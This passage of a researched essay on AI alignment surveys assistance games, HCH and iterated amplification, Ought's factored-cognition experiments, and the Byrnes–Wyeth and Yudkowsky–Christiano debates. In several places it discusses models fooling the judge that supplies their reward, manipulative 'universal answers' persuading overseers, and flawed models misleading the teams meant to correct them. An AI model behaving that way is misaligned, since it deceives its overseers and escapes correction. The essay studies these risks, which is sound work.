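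Finally, after a practice round, 16 people each built a house alone, with the second imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human assistant, in varying order. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

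AssistanceZero clearly beat the assistant trained to imitate a human, but it didn't beat that human. The comparison also put imitation at a disadvantage, because the imitator was trained on recordings of only nine building sessions. One trained on thousands might have been much more helpful. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on people's ratings, since it is hard to rate a single step such as moving left.

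They could also draw goals from a collection of existing houses and calculate exactly how many blocks were wrong, which isn't possible in most applications. For a general assistant, somebody would have to specify the range of things people might want and how to measure success, and Carey expects errors in those specifications.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how this might work for language models, though they haven't tested it. One model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Asking questions about unclear requests would help the assistant complete the task. Convincing the simulated person that a failed task had succeeded would gain it nothing, because the judge would be given the task. But the judge's verdict would then be the objective, so an assistant that misled the judge would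 get the same reward as one that completed the task.

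## Copies of a person consulting one another

In an assistance game, the machine judges plans by its own estimate of what a person wants. Christiano preferred to keep a person's judgement in charge and strengthen it. His short post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016) describes an ideal version of this. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it with the machine's help. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls the process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

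Christiano considered HCH the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. We can't observe what Hugh would conclude about a tax reform after ten years of study, but we can observe what he writes after an hour with the answers to a few smaller questions in front of him. HCH builds the long deliberation out of such hours, so each copy of Hugh works under the ordinary conditions in which Christiano was most willing to trust a person's ratings.

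### One question and 11,111 hours

Suppose Hugh has to choose between two designs for a city's public transport. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, show how he might split up this question. He could ask copies of himself which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The copy asked about cost could ask separately about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The copy asked about construction could ask what similar projects cost and how this one differs from them. A copy further down might only have to look up the price of one tunnel.

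Each copy then reports its answer to the copy above it. Suppose one copy reports that similar tunnels cost about £200 million per kilometre, and another that wet ground will add about a quarter. The copy above them combines these into a figure of £250 million, which may be all that the next copy up sees about tunnels. At the top, Hugh might have to weigh a cheaper network against worse service for one district. That choice is partly a value judgement, and copies lower down will have made smaller ones on his behalf.

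If everyone has one hour and asks ten subquestions, and there are four levels below the top, the total is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 hours, or about five and a half working years. The answer could arrive within a day because most of the copies can work at the same time.

However, if Hugh studied the question himself for five and a half years, he would learn a great deal and could connect something from the first year with something from the fifth. Each copy in the tree can learn only what an hour allows. The hope is only that a large, well-organised team of beginners can match an expert.

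In the comments on the post, a reader, cousin_it, asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had a day and ten queries. Together they would do about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that they might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could pass each other references to material without copying it out. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

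### Training a model to replace the tree

Nobody has perfect copies of Hugh, so Christiano's post also defines versions that somebody could build. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. Christiano pointed out that this system can't be more capable than the algorithm it uses, and he suspected it would be less capable. In another, an RL algorithm looks for the answer that a person would rate most highly after consulting the system. He thought this system could probably be as capable as its algorithm, but it again optimises for a person's approval.

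Iterated amplification, the method that Christiano and colleagues tested, is a way to train such a system. Call the person $H$ and the model $X$. In the amplification step, $H$ answers a question by putting subquestions to several copies of $X$ and combining their answers. In the distillation step, $X$ learns to predict the answers that this team produces. Then the steps repeat:

$$X_{n+1}\approx \mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X_n).$$

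At first the model's answers are useless, so $X_1$ learns to imitate the person working alone. $X_2$ imitates the person with $X_1$ helping her, which approximates a tree with one level below the top. If nothing went wrong, $X_5$ would approximate the tree of 11,111 hours, although nobody spent more than an hour on any training question. In practice, the researchers ran the steps continuously instead of in separate rounds. They also trained a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how she would combine the answers, so that it could produce most of the training data.

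The loop is the same as in expert iteration, with a person and her helpers in place of the search. The important difference is that the only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and combines the answers, whereas a game has rules that determine who won.

The finished model answers in one go and doesn't contain the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally won't follow the procedure the person used. They see this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But because the model copies the team's answers and not its reasoning, people can't assume that it reached an answer the way Hugh would have.

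### The experiment of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks. One is equivalent to finding where a given card ends up after 13 shuffles by a machine that shuffles 64 cards in exactly the same way each time. This can be done by finding where the card is after six shuffles, finding where a card in that position goes after six more, and looking up the effect of one final shuffle. Two or three shuffles take only a few look-ups. Once the model can do those, its answers can be combined to handle four to seven shuffles, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63.

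A short program, not a person, did the splitting. The number of times the researchers had to consult it varied by task:

| Task | Calls to the splitting program |
| --- | --- |
| Repeat a shuffle up to 63 times | 7,000 |
| Evaluate a variable defined by a chain of formulas | 6,000 |
| Add up all the values that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Find the label shared by a connected group of points | 20,000 |
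| Find the shortest path through a network | 24,000 |

The same kind of model, trained on correct answers for comparison, needed tens of millions of them. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks without being given any correct answers to the full questions, and it needed at most modestly more training steps. It used about twice as much computation per question because the team had to work out each answer before the model could learn from it.

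The shuffle task also shows how errors pass through the loop. The model was always less accurate than the team it was imitating, consistent with the ceiling argument. The team was slightly less accurate on each new level of difficulty than the model was on the level below, because it needed several correct answers from the model to produce one correct answer. Training still worked because the model kept improving at the lower levels.

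So the loop can be stable without an external reward, which was not obvious in advance. But the splitting program used a correct method for each task and got the right answer whenever it asked for a basic fact. Christiano and colleagues say the experiment does not show whether people can split up interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn to imitate them doing so. They also expected that many important applications would use the team's judgements as a reward and train the model to maximise it, which would bring back the problems of optimising for approval.

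They gave several reasons for optimism about real questions. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, because even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better than itself to imitate. The copies can work one after another, which suits tasks that are hard to do in parallel, and they have no rivalries or office politics. Human organisations achieve a lot without these advantages.

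The model improves only if distillation preserves enough of the gain from teamwork. Suppose each round of teamwork raises some measure of skill by 10%. If imitation then loses 5% of the resulting skill, the net gain is 4.5% per round, but if it loses 10%, the model gets 1% worse each round.

### People working in pieces

Ought, a research organisation that wanted to use machine learning to support deliberation, tested the human part of the idea. It called the idea factored cognition, in which people solve a hard problem in small pieces and each person knows little about the rest. Ought (2018) described two sets of early experiments.

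In the first, called Relay, participants worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Each person worked for ten minutes and then left notes for the next. 98 people signed up and made 281 contributions to 40 problems, of which they solved four.

This result is weaker evidence against HCH than it looks, because each problem received only about seven contributions on average, or 70 minutes of work. Some participants couldn't have solved the problems in any amount of time, and people sometimes passed on buggy programs. Newcomers also tended to make as much progress as they could in their ten minutes, when leaving their work tidy for the next person would have helped more. An organiser's 2020 write-up, *Solving math problems by relay*, says the experiment wasn't very informative because nobody could tell whether the problems,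 the teams or the software had caused the failures.

The second set of experiments used a program called Mosaic, which arranged questions in a tree as HCH does. Between seven and ten people took part in each of seven one-hour sessions, mostly answering reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. In most sessions, they had about 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least an hour or two, so the group finished only a few of those it attempted.

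Ought thought that participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time, and found factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It described the experiments as exploratory and doubted that they had reached the difficult part of the problem. The experiments do show that splitting up a question can waste a lot of time. A trained model would avoid most of this delay when people use it, but someone would still have to spend the time during training.

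Ought later had people evaluate answers in pieces instead of producing them. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants could not tell true claims from false ones when there was no supporting argument, but they did better than chance across a range of settings when the arguments had one or two levels of supporting claims.

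This suggests that people can sometimes find a bad step in an argument without understanding all of it, which is what an overseer with many helpers would need to do. But beating chance is a low standard, and anyone who read the whole review would presumably have done much better. Ought also warned of the method's limitations. None of its experiments came close to testing whether a group of people who each work on part of a problem can outperform an expert.

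### A million steps without a mistake

Even a small error rate is a serious problem for any large tree. If a process has 1,000 steps and each is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is only $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. With a million steps, the chance is practically zero.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that voting can overcome this. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that language models working alone could reliably solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but that their success rate fell to zero with more.

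Their system, MAKER, used a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and its mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is at least

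$$\left(1+\Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

When $p$ is 99.9% and the task has a million steps, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model without special training in reasoning, and the system made every move correctly.

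Voting is efficient here because each step is tiny. Two answers are likely to match if each gives only the next move, but much less likely to match if each gives 100 moves in a row. Under the paper's assumptions, the computation needed therefore rises exponentially with the number of moves in each call.

Like the vote among chess players, the method works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If the model made the same mistake on a particular step 60% of the time and was otherwise right, voting until one answer led by three would select the mistake 77% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues tried to reduce such shared errors by discarding badly formatted or unusually long answers, since both were signs of faulty reasoning. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Even with it, one step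 took 18 rounds of voting.

The result is strong evidence that unreliable workers can carry out a very long plan reliably. But people supplied the strategy and defined the steps, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated following a plan from having the insight to make one, and tested only the first. Hugh has to do both, and his copies can't settle a disagreement about a transport policy by checking whether two answers match exactly.

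### Models that call themselves

In more recent systems, the language model does the splitting. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores a long text outside the model and lets the model write code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call itself on each piece. The system handled texts more than ten times as long as the model could otherwise read at once.

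They compared it with other ways of handling long texts, using GPT-5 on four kinds of task. Its median advantage was 26% over repeatedly summarising the text and 13% over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It was 130% better than another system that could also write code and call a model on subproblems, so making such calls isn't enough to match its performance, and how a system manages the text matters a great deal. The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to work recursively. Its median improvement was 28%, and it came close to ordinary GPT-5 on three of the tasks.

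These tasks mostly require a system to find and combine information in a supplied text. They test whether splitting up the work helps a model read more, not whether it helps the model think better than the people it learned from. GPT-5's training also included reinforcement learning, so the results can't show how well pure imitation would perform.

Researchers have since described the design more formally. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model that reaches a subproblem pauses and opens a new context to solve it. That context can open others in the same way, and each returns only its answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats this as one possible rule for choosing what goes into a model's context at each step, alongside summaries, retrieval and a sliding window over recent text. The structure is very close to HCH. In both, whoever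 asks a question gets the answer without the work behind it, which is the feature that made Ought's experiments difficult.

### Answers that spread, and tasks that don't split

The definition of HCH can also allow more than one answer to the same question. Suppose whenever somebody asks Hugh whether a drug is safe, he puts the same question to the machine and repeats its answer. Then a machine that always answers "yes" imitates him perfectly, and so does one that always answers "no". The 2026 definition of recursive models handles a related case, in which the chain of calls never ends, by giving no result.

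Another reader of Christiano's post, Vaniver, suggested that Hugh should answer the questions he can and otherwise ask only simpler ones. To prove a theorem, for instance, he could ask for proofs of three smaller results that would imply it, and the copies could split those up further. This would work, although different branches might prove the same small result thousands of times. Fixing the number of levels also removes the ambiguity, because the people at the bottom have no machine to consult.

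cousin_it described a more worrying possibility, a "universal answer" that persuades whoever reads it to give the same answer. If such a text exists, a machine that returns it to every question fits the definition of HCH. Christiano agreed that there may be several solutions, and said that somebody would have to do the work of ruling out the bad ones.

With a fixed number of levels, somebody has to write the harmful text first, but in a large tree many people could. If each person has a one in 10,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one of 11,111 people does is 67%. Everyone above the writer is another copy of Hugh, with the same weaknesses, so a text that persuades one of them will probably persuade the next.

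Hugh could protect himself by accepting only short answers or refusing unfamiliar arguments. Ought had considered limiting the input and output of each piece of work to 400 characters, for a different reason. But a limit that keeps out a manipulative argument may also keep out a correct one that takes three pages to explain. Christiano acknowledges in his post that the system can do less the more guarded the person is.

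Some tasks may also be hard to split. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether any of the 40 clauses in a contract conflict. A copy could check each pair, which takes 780 comparisons. If a problem appears only when three clauses apply together, there are 9,880 combinations to check. An experienced lawyer might notice the conflict while reading, because she has the whole contract in mind. If somebody knows what to look for, the tree can replace her understanding with a huge amount of labour, but it is less clear how it would find a problem that no one had thought to ask about.

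Finally, training may introduce undesirable behaviour that wasn't in the team. If each round of distillation had a 2% chance of doing this unnoticed, the chance of it happening at least once in ten rounds would be 18%. The flawed model would then help produce the training data for its successor. A stronger team might catch the flaw in a later round, but only if the flawed model didn't mislead it.

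### Yudkowsky's challenges and Christiano's replies

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) collects Yudkowsky's objections to the plan, with Christiano's replies. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real, and the two disagreed mainly about how hard they would be to overcome.

Yudkowsky's first objection is that a system made of well-meaning people can do things that none of them intends. He draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man in a room follows written rules for replying to messages in Chinese. The room can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the man understands none of it, so he can't use the room to order the food he likes. Similarly, if thousands of people each handle a fragment of a plan that nobody understands, they can't use their good intentions to guide it.

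Christiano replied that he had never argued that good parts make a good whole. He thought systems become dangerous through particular kinds of optimisation, not by accident. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. Avoiding harmful optimisation is a clearer target, but it requires people to recognise such optimisation in a process too large for any of them to follow.

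As a test, Yudkowsky imagined workers who start with basic arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then disappear. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus. He suspected that they could succeed only by running a program they didn't understand, and that this program, not the workers, would then determine what the system did. Christiano proposed experiments on tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Ought's studies were a step in that direction, but they were too small to resolve the disagreement.

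Yudkowsky also warned that the tree might find better answers by trying many and keeping the ones its members liked, which has the same weakness as any powerful search for answers that win approval. Christiano "definitely" agreed that this would bring them back to the original problem. He said amplification works only if the tree can become more capable without such a search.

Christiano had used AlphaGo as a model for amplification, but Yudkowsky objected that amplification lacks AlphaGo's outside check, the result of the game. Suppose a network's moves improve a little when it computes for longer, and someone trains a second network to predict the outcome of that longer computation, then repeats the process. If the original network would never become very strong however long it ran, neither will its successors. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person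 think for as long as she likes, but he believed that people who thought for long enough would reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

Their sharpest disagreement with the original idea of HCH concerned the quality of the copies. The plan interested Yudkowsky mainly because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. He contrasted this with a program trained to solve Rubik's cubes. Its developers can check that it solves them, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals. An exact copy of a person would have no hidden behaviour of this kind, but a copy that merely seems human might have any that people can't detect.

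But exact imitation is extremely difficult. Yudkowsky argued that beating a great Go player is easier than copying his style so well that a scholar can't tell the difference. A machine able to imitate people exactly might therefore have to be more intelligent than they are, and someone would have to make it safe first.

Christiano agreed, and said that perfect imitation was neither plausible nor part of his plan. He expected to use imperfect copies that would "mess up all over the place" without becoming malicious. To keep them safe, he wanted a smarter overseer with some access to the model's internal workings, and ways to find the situations where a model would behave worst. He considered both hard, unsolved problems, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

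This reply considerably weakens the case for HCH as a safe route to superhuman judgement. Perfect copies would inherit Hugh's values by definition, but the copies anyone could build would depend on oversight for their safety, as other approaches do.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed whether the plan would be efficient enough to be practical. Untrustworthy predictors could be used by training a million of them, comparing their predictions and checking disagreements against real people. Yudkowsky estimated that this could take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day, or about 56,000 working years in total. Christiano thought a cleverer method would need far fewer samples, but he had already become pessimistic about using large groups of predictors. He agreed that a system a million times slower than its competitors would be useless, and thought that even a tenfold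 slowdown would almost certainly be fatal to the plan.

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme wouldn't work unless somebody already had an aligned superintelligence. He was still excited by Christiano's thinking and recommended giving him as much money as he could use.

### A helper who is slightly smarter

Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation (ARAD), a 2025 proposal, keeps Christiano's alternation between a stronger team and a model that imitates it. But the person consults one AI adviser, slightly smarter than she is, instead of many copies of herself. Developers can train the adviser by any method that works. She consults it under strict rules, which should guarantee that its advice does her no harm on average. A model then learns to imitate the person and her adviser together, takes her place, and gets a slightly smarter adviser of its own.

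This example, adapted from the proposal, shows what such rules might look like. A woman can take $6 or the contents of a box picked at random from ten, each of which holds either $10 or nothing. Her adviser can open some of the boxes and show her what is inside. If it shows her seven full boxes, the gamble is worth at least $7 and she should take it. If it shows her only five, it may have left the others closed because they are empty. The gamble might then be worth only $5, so she should take the $6.

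Now suppose she knows that the adviser couldn't have opened the other five boxes. It can't have been hiding their contents, so she can treat each as having an even chance of being full. The gamble is then worth $7.50 and she should accept it. In the original example, the boxes are mathematical problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. More generally, a person can use advice from somebody she doesn't trust if she can verify it and knows the limits of what the adviser could have worked out.

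In the most cautious version, the person chooses which mathematical statements she wants proved, and a simple program checks the proofs. The adviser can influence her only by failing to produce a proof. That would make her very hard to manipulate, but few real decisions depend on a provable statement. The proposal is meant to extend to weaker kinds of argument, but most of the mathematics for this doesn't exist yet.

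ARAD does not need to split every problem into pieces, because the adviser can think about a problem as a whole. But the system's ability no longer comes entirely from copies of a person, since the adviser is produced by ordinary optimisation. Safety depends on the rules for consulting the adviser and on developers making it only slightly smarter than the person. The plan still requires faithful imitation at every step.

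The researcher who proposed ARAD put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 25% even if everyone did everything right. He later added a note saying he doubted it was workable as a plan, though it might still help with theory. ARAD's rules require a known limit on what the adviser could have worked out, but a language model may already have done an enormous amount of that work during training.

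## Whether imitators could invent new fields of knowledge

In HCH, each copy of Hugh stops after an hour, so nobody in the tree becomes an expert. Human knowledge, by contrast, has grown through people who spend years learning a field, come to think about it in new ways and then add to it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like the brain, argues that systems trained to imitate people could not do this, even if millions of them worked for centuries.

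Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), points out that people invented language, science and industry without anyone supplying the answers, using the same brains they had in prehistoric Africa. He then imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world to work in, and opening the box after the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether the models would have produced new sciences and technologies, and thinks that language models of the kind that existed in early 2026 could not do this.

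Byrnes accepts that these models deeply and broadly understand what people have written. He doubts only that they could keep adding to it by themselves. One commenter objected that if a box of people would produce science and a box of imitators wouldn't, then the imitators are bad at imitating people. Byrnes largely agrees, since he thinks an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed. The disagreement is about whether any practical training method could produce an imitator that good.

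### Copying a learner without learning

Continual learning is lasting change in what a system knows and can do as it gains experience. Byrnes's standard examples are AlphaZero learning over millions of games of self-play and a person learning over 20 years in a career. In both cases the learner itself changes. He argues that no set of notes could make a 15-year-old as capable as the world expert she might be at 35.

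A language model's weights, the adjustable parameters that hold what it has learned, normally stay fixed once training ends. After that, the model can only respond to its context, which is the text it has been given and the text it has written so far. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that longer contexts might be enough for a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes thinks models can imitate a few steps of learning within their context, so longer contexts might be enough for a minute of such a country's thinking, but not for a century of it.

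To explain why, Byrnes imagines a transformer that learns to predict another program's moves at every stage as that program learns the Atari game Breakout. The program starts with random moves and improves over a million updates to its weights. The transformer's own weights are then frozen. Byrnes expects the transformer to play about as well as the best play it saw, but not to keep improving as the program would. To keep improving, it would have to calculate the effect of millions of weight updates using only the temporary values inside a fixed network. He concludes that the only practical way to work out their effect is to carry out the updates, and that a system that does so is running a learning algorithm rather than imitating one.

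Similarly, Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate someone both before and after they spend a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, since plenty of people have written with and without that knowledge. But he doubts that the model can imitate the learning in between well enough to repeat it in a subject that nobody has studied yet.

### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes's best-known example in this debate is a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors. Developers would train a language model on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They would then put several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context and ask it difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

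Byrnes's reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. A student who opens the book in the middle is lost too, but after some weeks her brain has changed and she understands the same page. The model's weights don't change, however many times it reads the page. Even if the student could send her notes back in time, Byrnes says, her earlier self would need weeks to absorb them.

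He likewise believes that a series of competent adults who had never seen linear algebra would never invent it if each worked for an hour and passed on notes, because an hour isn't long enough to absorb the work so far. This is a direct objection to HCH, and Ought's relay experiment was too small to test it.

Nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it. As indirect evidence, he mentions that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that some people doing very original work find that models fall back on familiar concepts, and that models struggle with large, unusual codebases that aren't on the internet. This evidence also fits the milder conclusion that models learn new ideas from context slowly and unreliably. The experiment would also be hard to run fairly, because removing everything that depends on linear algebra would remove much of modern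 physics and statistics, and the resulting model might do badly for that reason alone.

### How much thinking fits into one pass

A transformer processes text through a series of layers, each building on the results of the ones before it. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes one pass through all the layers. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so layer 4 at a later word can't use what layer 7 computed at an earlier word. If a model has 80 layers and needs two to build each new concept on the last, it can build at most 40 such concepts in a pass, however long the textbook is.

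A commenter called Alex replied that a model can write things down. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so a model with 80 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to 800,000 steps in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation, and use that explanation when it turns to matrix multiplication.

Byrnes answered that the model's notes are just more textbook for it to read. The model reads them with the same weights and has one pass to understand them well enough to write the next useful token. If no textbook can explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass, its own notes can't either.

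Alex made three further arguments. The model's notes might suit it much better than any textbook, because it could try many explanations and keep those it could use most easily. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such notes and to detect when it had failed to understand something. The context can also serve as a kind of memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read and uses them in later passes, much as it uses its weights.

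*Cartridges* (2025), from Hazy Research, reports that this memory takes up 84 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens in Llama 70B, an open model whose weights take up about 140 gigabytes. At that rate, 10 million tokens, which one commenter equated with a year of a teacher's talking, would need about 6.6 terabytes, or 47 times as much as the weights. Cost therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than lack of space. But the model computes the stored results with fixed weights, and the same limit on depth applies however many it stores.

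Alex and Byrnes agree on how transformers work but disagree about whether any text could bring a model up to date quickly enough for it to take the next step. Byrnes shows that a model has to rebuild its understanding in every pass, but not that it can't. A person who has learned what a matrix is doesn't go through the whole definition each time she uses one, and a good summary might similarly save a model many layers of work. The model also needs only enough understanding to write the next token correctly. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, a language model completed more than a million steps with very little context at each one, though people had supplied the method.

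Alex conceded that the models of the time were bad at this and that learning to predict text might never teach it. If reinforcement learning has to teach it, the system is no longer a pure imitator. He also doubted that AI systems would need to invent anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research, since existing concepts may be enough. Another commenter found Byrnes more convincing, because human learning involves long chains of changes and it seems very inefficient to fit them into a few layers.

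Several of these points concern transformers rather than imitation itself. One commenter noted that a network with a memory it could rewrite at every step might avoid the limit on depth. Byrnes accepts that such a network could imitate another learning algorithm in principle, but he doesn't believe training would ever find the right settings, or that the result would run at a reasonable cost.

### Imitating the way people learn

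Cole Wyeth, who argued with Byrnes about this in 2025, thinks a better imitator could learn because people learn. He wants better algorithms that imitate people accurately over longer and longer periods, rather than a model trained on human text and then given a separate learning method with its own objective. A person changes over a month of study, so a model that imitates them accurately over that month has to change in the same way.

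Byrnes asked whether an imitator that watched AlphaZero improve from a rating of 0 to 2500 could continue the process by itself and reach 3500. If it couldn't, he asked, why would an imitator that had watched science develop from 1900 to 2025 be able to continue developing it? Wyeth answered that a future imitator could do both, as long as it could use a chess simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero did. Byrnes thought it could do neither.

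They came closer to agreeing on a more precise version of the claim. If developers wrote down a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings, and that family included the human way of learning, they could use imitation to find the settings that match it. Byrnes agreed that this would work in principle, but he objected that, in practice, testing a learning algorithm means running it, so researchers usually search over only a handful of settings. Even ambitious searches, he says, cover about 100 bits of choices, whereas a program of only 10 kilobytes contains 80,000 bits.

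Researchers have trained transformers on records of other programs learning, hoping the transformers would pick up the ability to learn. Byrnes thinks the published results don't show this, because the transformer may simply have copied good strategies from near the end of the records. He suggests cutting the records off before the original program has finished improving, to see whether the transformer keeps improving. A commenter, glazgogabgolab, cited a graph in which a transformer seemed to outperform the program it learned from. Byrnes replied that the transformer had probably trained on later and better play than the graph showed, and glazgogabgolab conceded that he had misread it.

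Another commenter reported a small counterexample after training a network with a rewritable memory to imitate a standard method of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The network saw only 50 steps of the method at a time in training, but it kept learning successfully up to step 100. This method is a very simple learner to copy, because it only has to track how often it has tried each machine and how well each has paid. Still, the result shows that imitating a learner isn't impossible in general, and that the difficulty depends on how complicated the learner is.

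### Ramanujan's street

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raised a similar question about intuition in an earlier dispute about HCH. Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician known for finding results in flashes of insight that he often couldn't explain. HCH would "epistemically dominate" him if, roughly, its judgements were at least as good as his, even on matters where he relied on insight.

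In a famous story, a friend read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to $n$, where $n$ is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house $x$ add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. This means that

$$x^2=\frac{n(n+1)}{2},$$

and the answer is house 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a fraction nested inside a fraction without end, which solves the puzzle for streets of every length.

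A tree of ordinary people could easily solve the original puzzle, because there are only 451 possible streets and 451 copies of Hugh could each check one. With enough copies, HCH could also search through possible proofs until it found one for Ramanujan's general answer. But this search doesn't reproduce what made Ramanujan think of continued fractions, and it becomes impractically large for harder problems.

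Ramanujan's insight presumably came from years of work with formulas, which no copy of Hugh has done. HCH might simulate those years by calculating, one small step at a time, how a mathematician's brain changes. It would then depend on a process that none of its members understood, as Yudkowsky warned about amplification. So HCH might match Ramanujan's answers without anyone in it being able to explain why those answers should be trusted.

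### Which ideas to keep

Even if the models in the box could change their own weights, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to learn. Suppose they produce 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good, and keep whatever seems right to them. If they accept 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, they keep 90 of each. Half of what they learn is then wrong, and they use all of it to judge the next 1,000 ideas.

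Byrnes expects errors to build up in this way until the whole system fails. One commenter was more hopeful, arguing that random mistakes would do little harm and that each generation of models might be better than the last at noticing its own systematic mistakes. Christiano's amplification relies on a similar hope and also lacks an outside check.

Byrnes therefore argues that the selection has to depend on consequences, such as whether a machine built on the idea works. He calls this consequentialism, meaning the search for actions that bring about a desired result. The models would start with habits copied from people, but over the centuries more and more of what they knew would come from the selection process, until almost no human influence remained. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that language models will never go far beyond human knowledge if they continue to get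 their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case some other kind of AI will. If somebody changes them so that they can, that ability will come from consequentialism. Either way, he expects the AI that goes far beyond human knowledge to be ruthless unless researchers find a way to prevent it.

This argument moves quickly from testing ideas by their results to having goals in the world. People change their beliefs whenever something surprises them, and a commenter observed that this seems to be neither imitation nor a dangerous pursuit of goals. Byrnes replied that surprise can correct beliefs but can't settle what to do next, and that thinking a problem through involves many choices of that kind. That is fair, but the goal behind those choices could be narrow. A system that selects proofs by whether they are valid has no obvious reason to pursue anything else, and Byrnes is content for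 ruthless programs to play chess or design chips. His conclusion is more convincing for a system that has to found companies and run laboratories for years than for one that only does mathematics.

Other commenters thought that human-like goals might survive, since people also test their ideas against the world and most aren't ruthless. One commenter put the chance of getting "nice AIs" above 50% if developers kept repeating the training that gives a model its character while it learned. Byrnes answered that such training works because, in human writing, people who say they will be honest usually are. A model that had moved far from human writing might no longer make that connection. He argued that if a fixed judge supervised the model instead, strong optimisation would lead the model to fool the judge, and weak optimisation would fail to restrain it. Neither side has evidence about a system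 that learns for centuries, and Byrnes acknowledged that it is hard to argue about one that he doesn't think can exist.

### Sutton's case for experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also thinks that machines must keep learning, but for a different reason. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, he and his former student Khurram Javed describe their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any mind that every mind has to rely on rough approximations. In their view, an approximation that suits one part of the world will fail in another, so a system has to keep adjusting it to wherever it is.

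Sutton therefore calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake", because any program that generates such data describes a far smaller world than the real one. Javed gives the example of a drone that flies by echolocation, like a bat. Somebody would have to work out how such a drone should fly before they could generate the right training data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need an expert. By the same reasoning, the sealed box is a poor place to do science, because anyone living in its virtual world could develop mathematics but could learn only the physics that the designers had put in.

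Javed also says that current systems lack the ability to form new abstractions from experience and plan with them, which he sees as the ability behind major discoveries. Sutton went further and said that nobody in AI had yet built a system that learns a model of its world and plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero did this for board games and Atari in 2019, so Sutton's claim holds only if the system must also discover its own abstractions, as Javed specifies.

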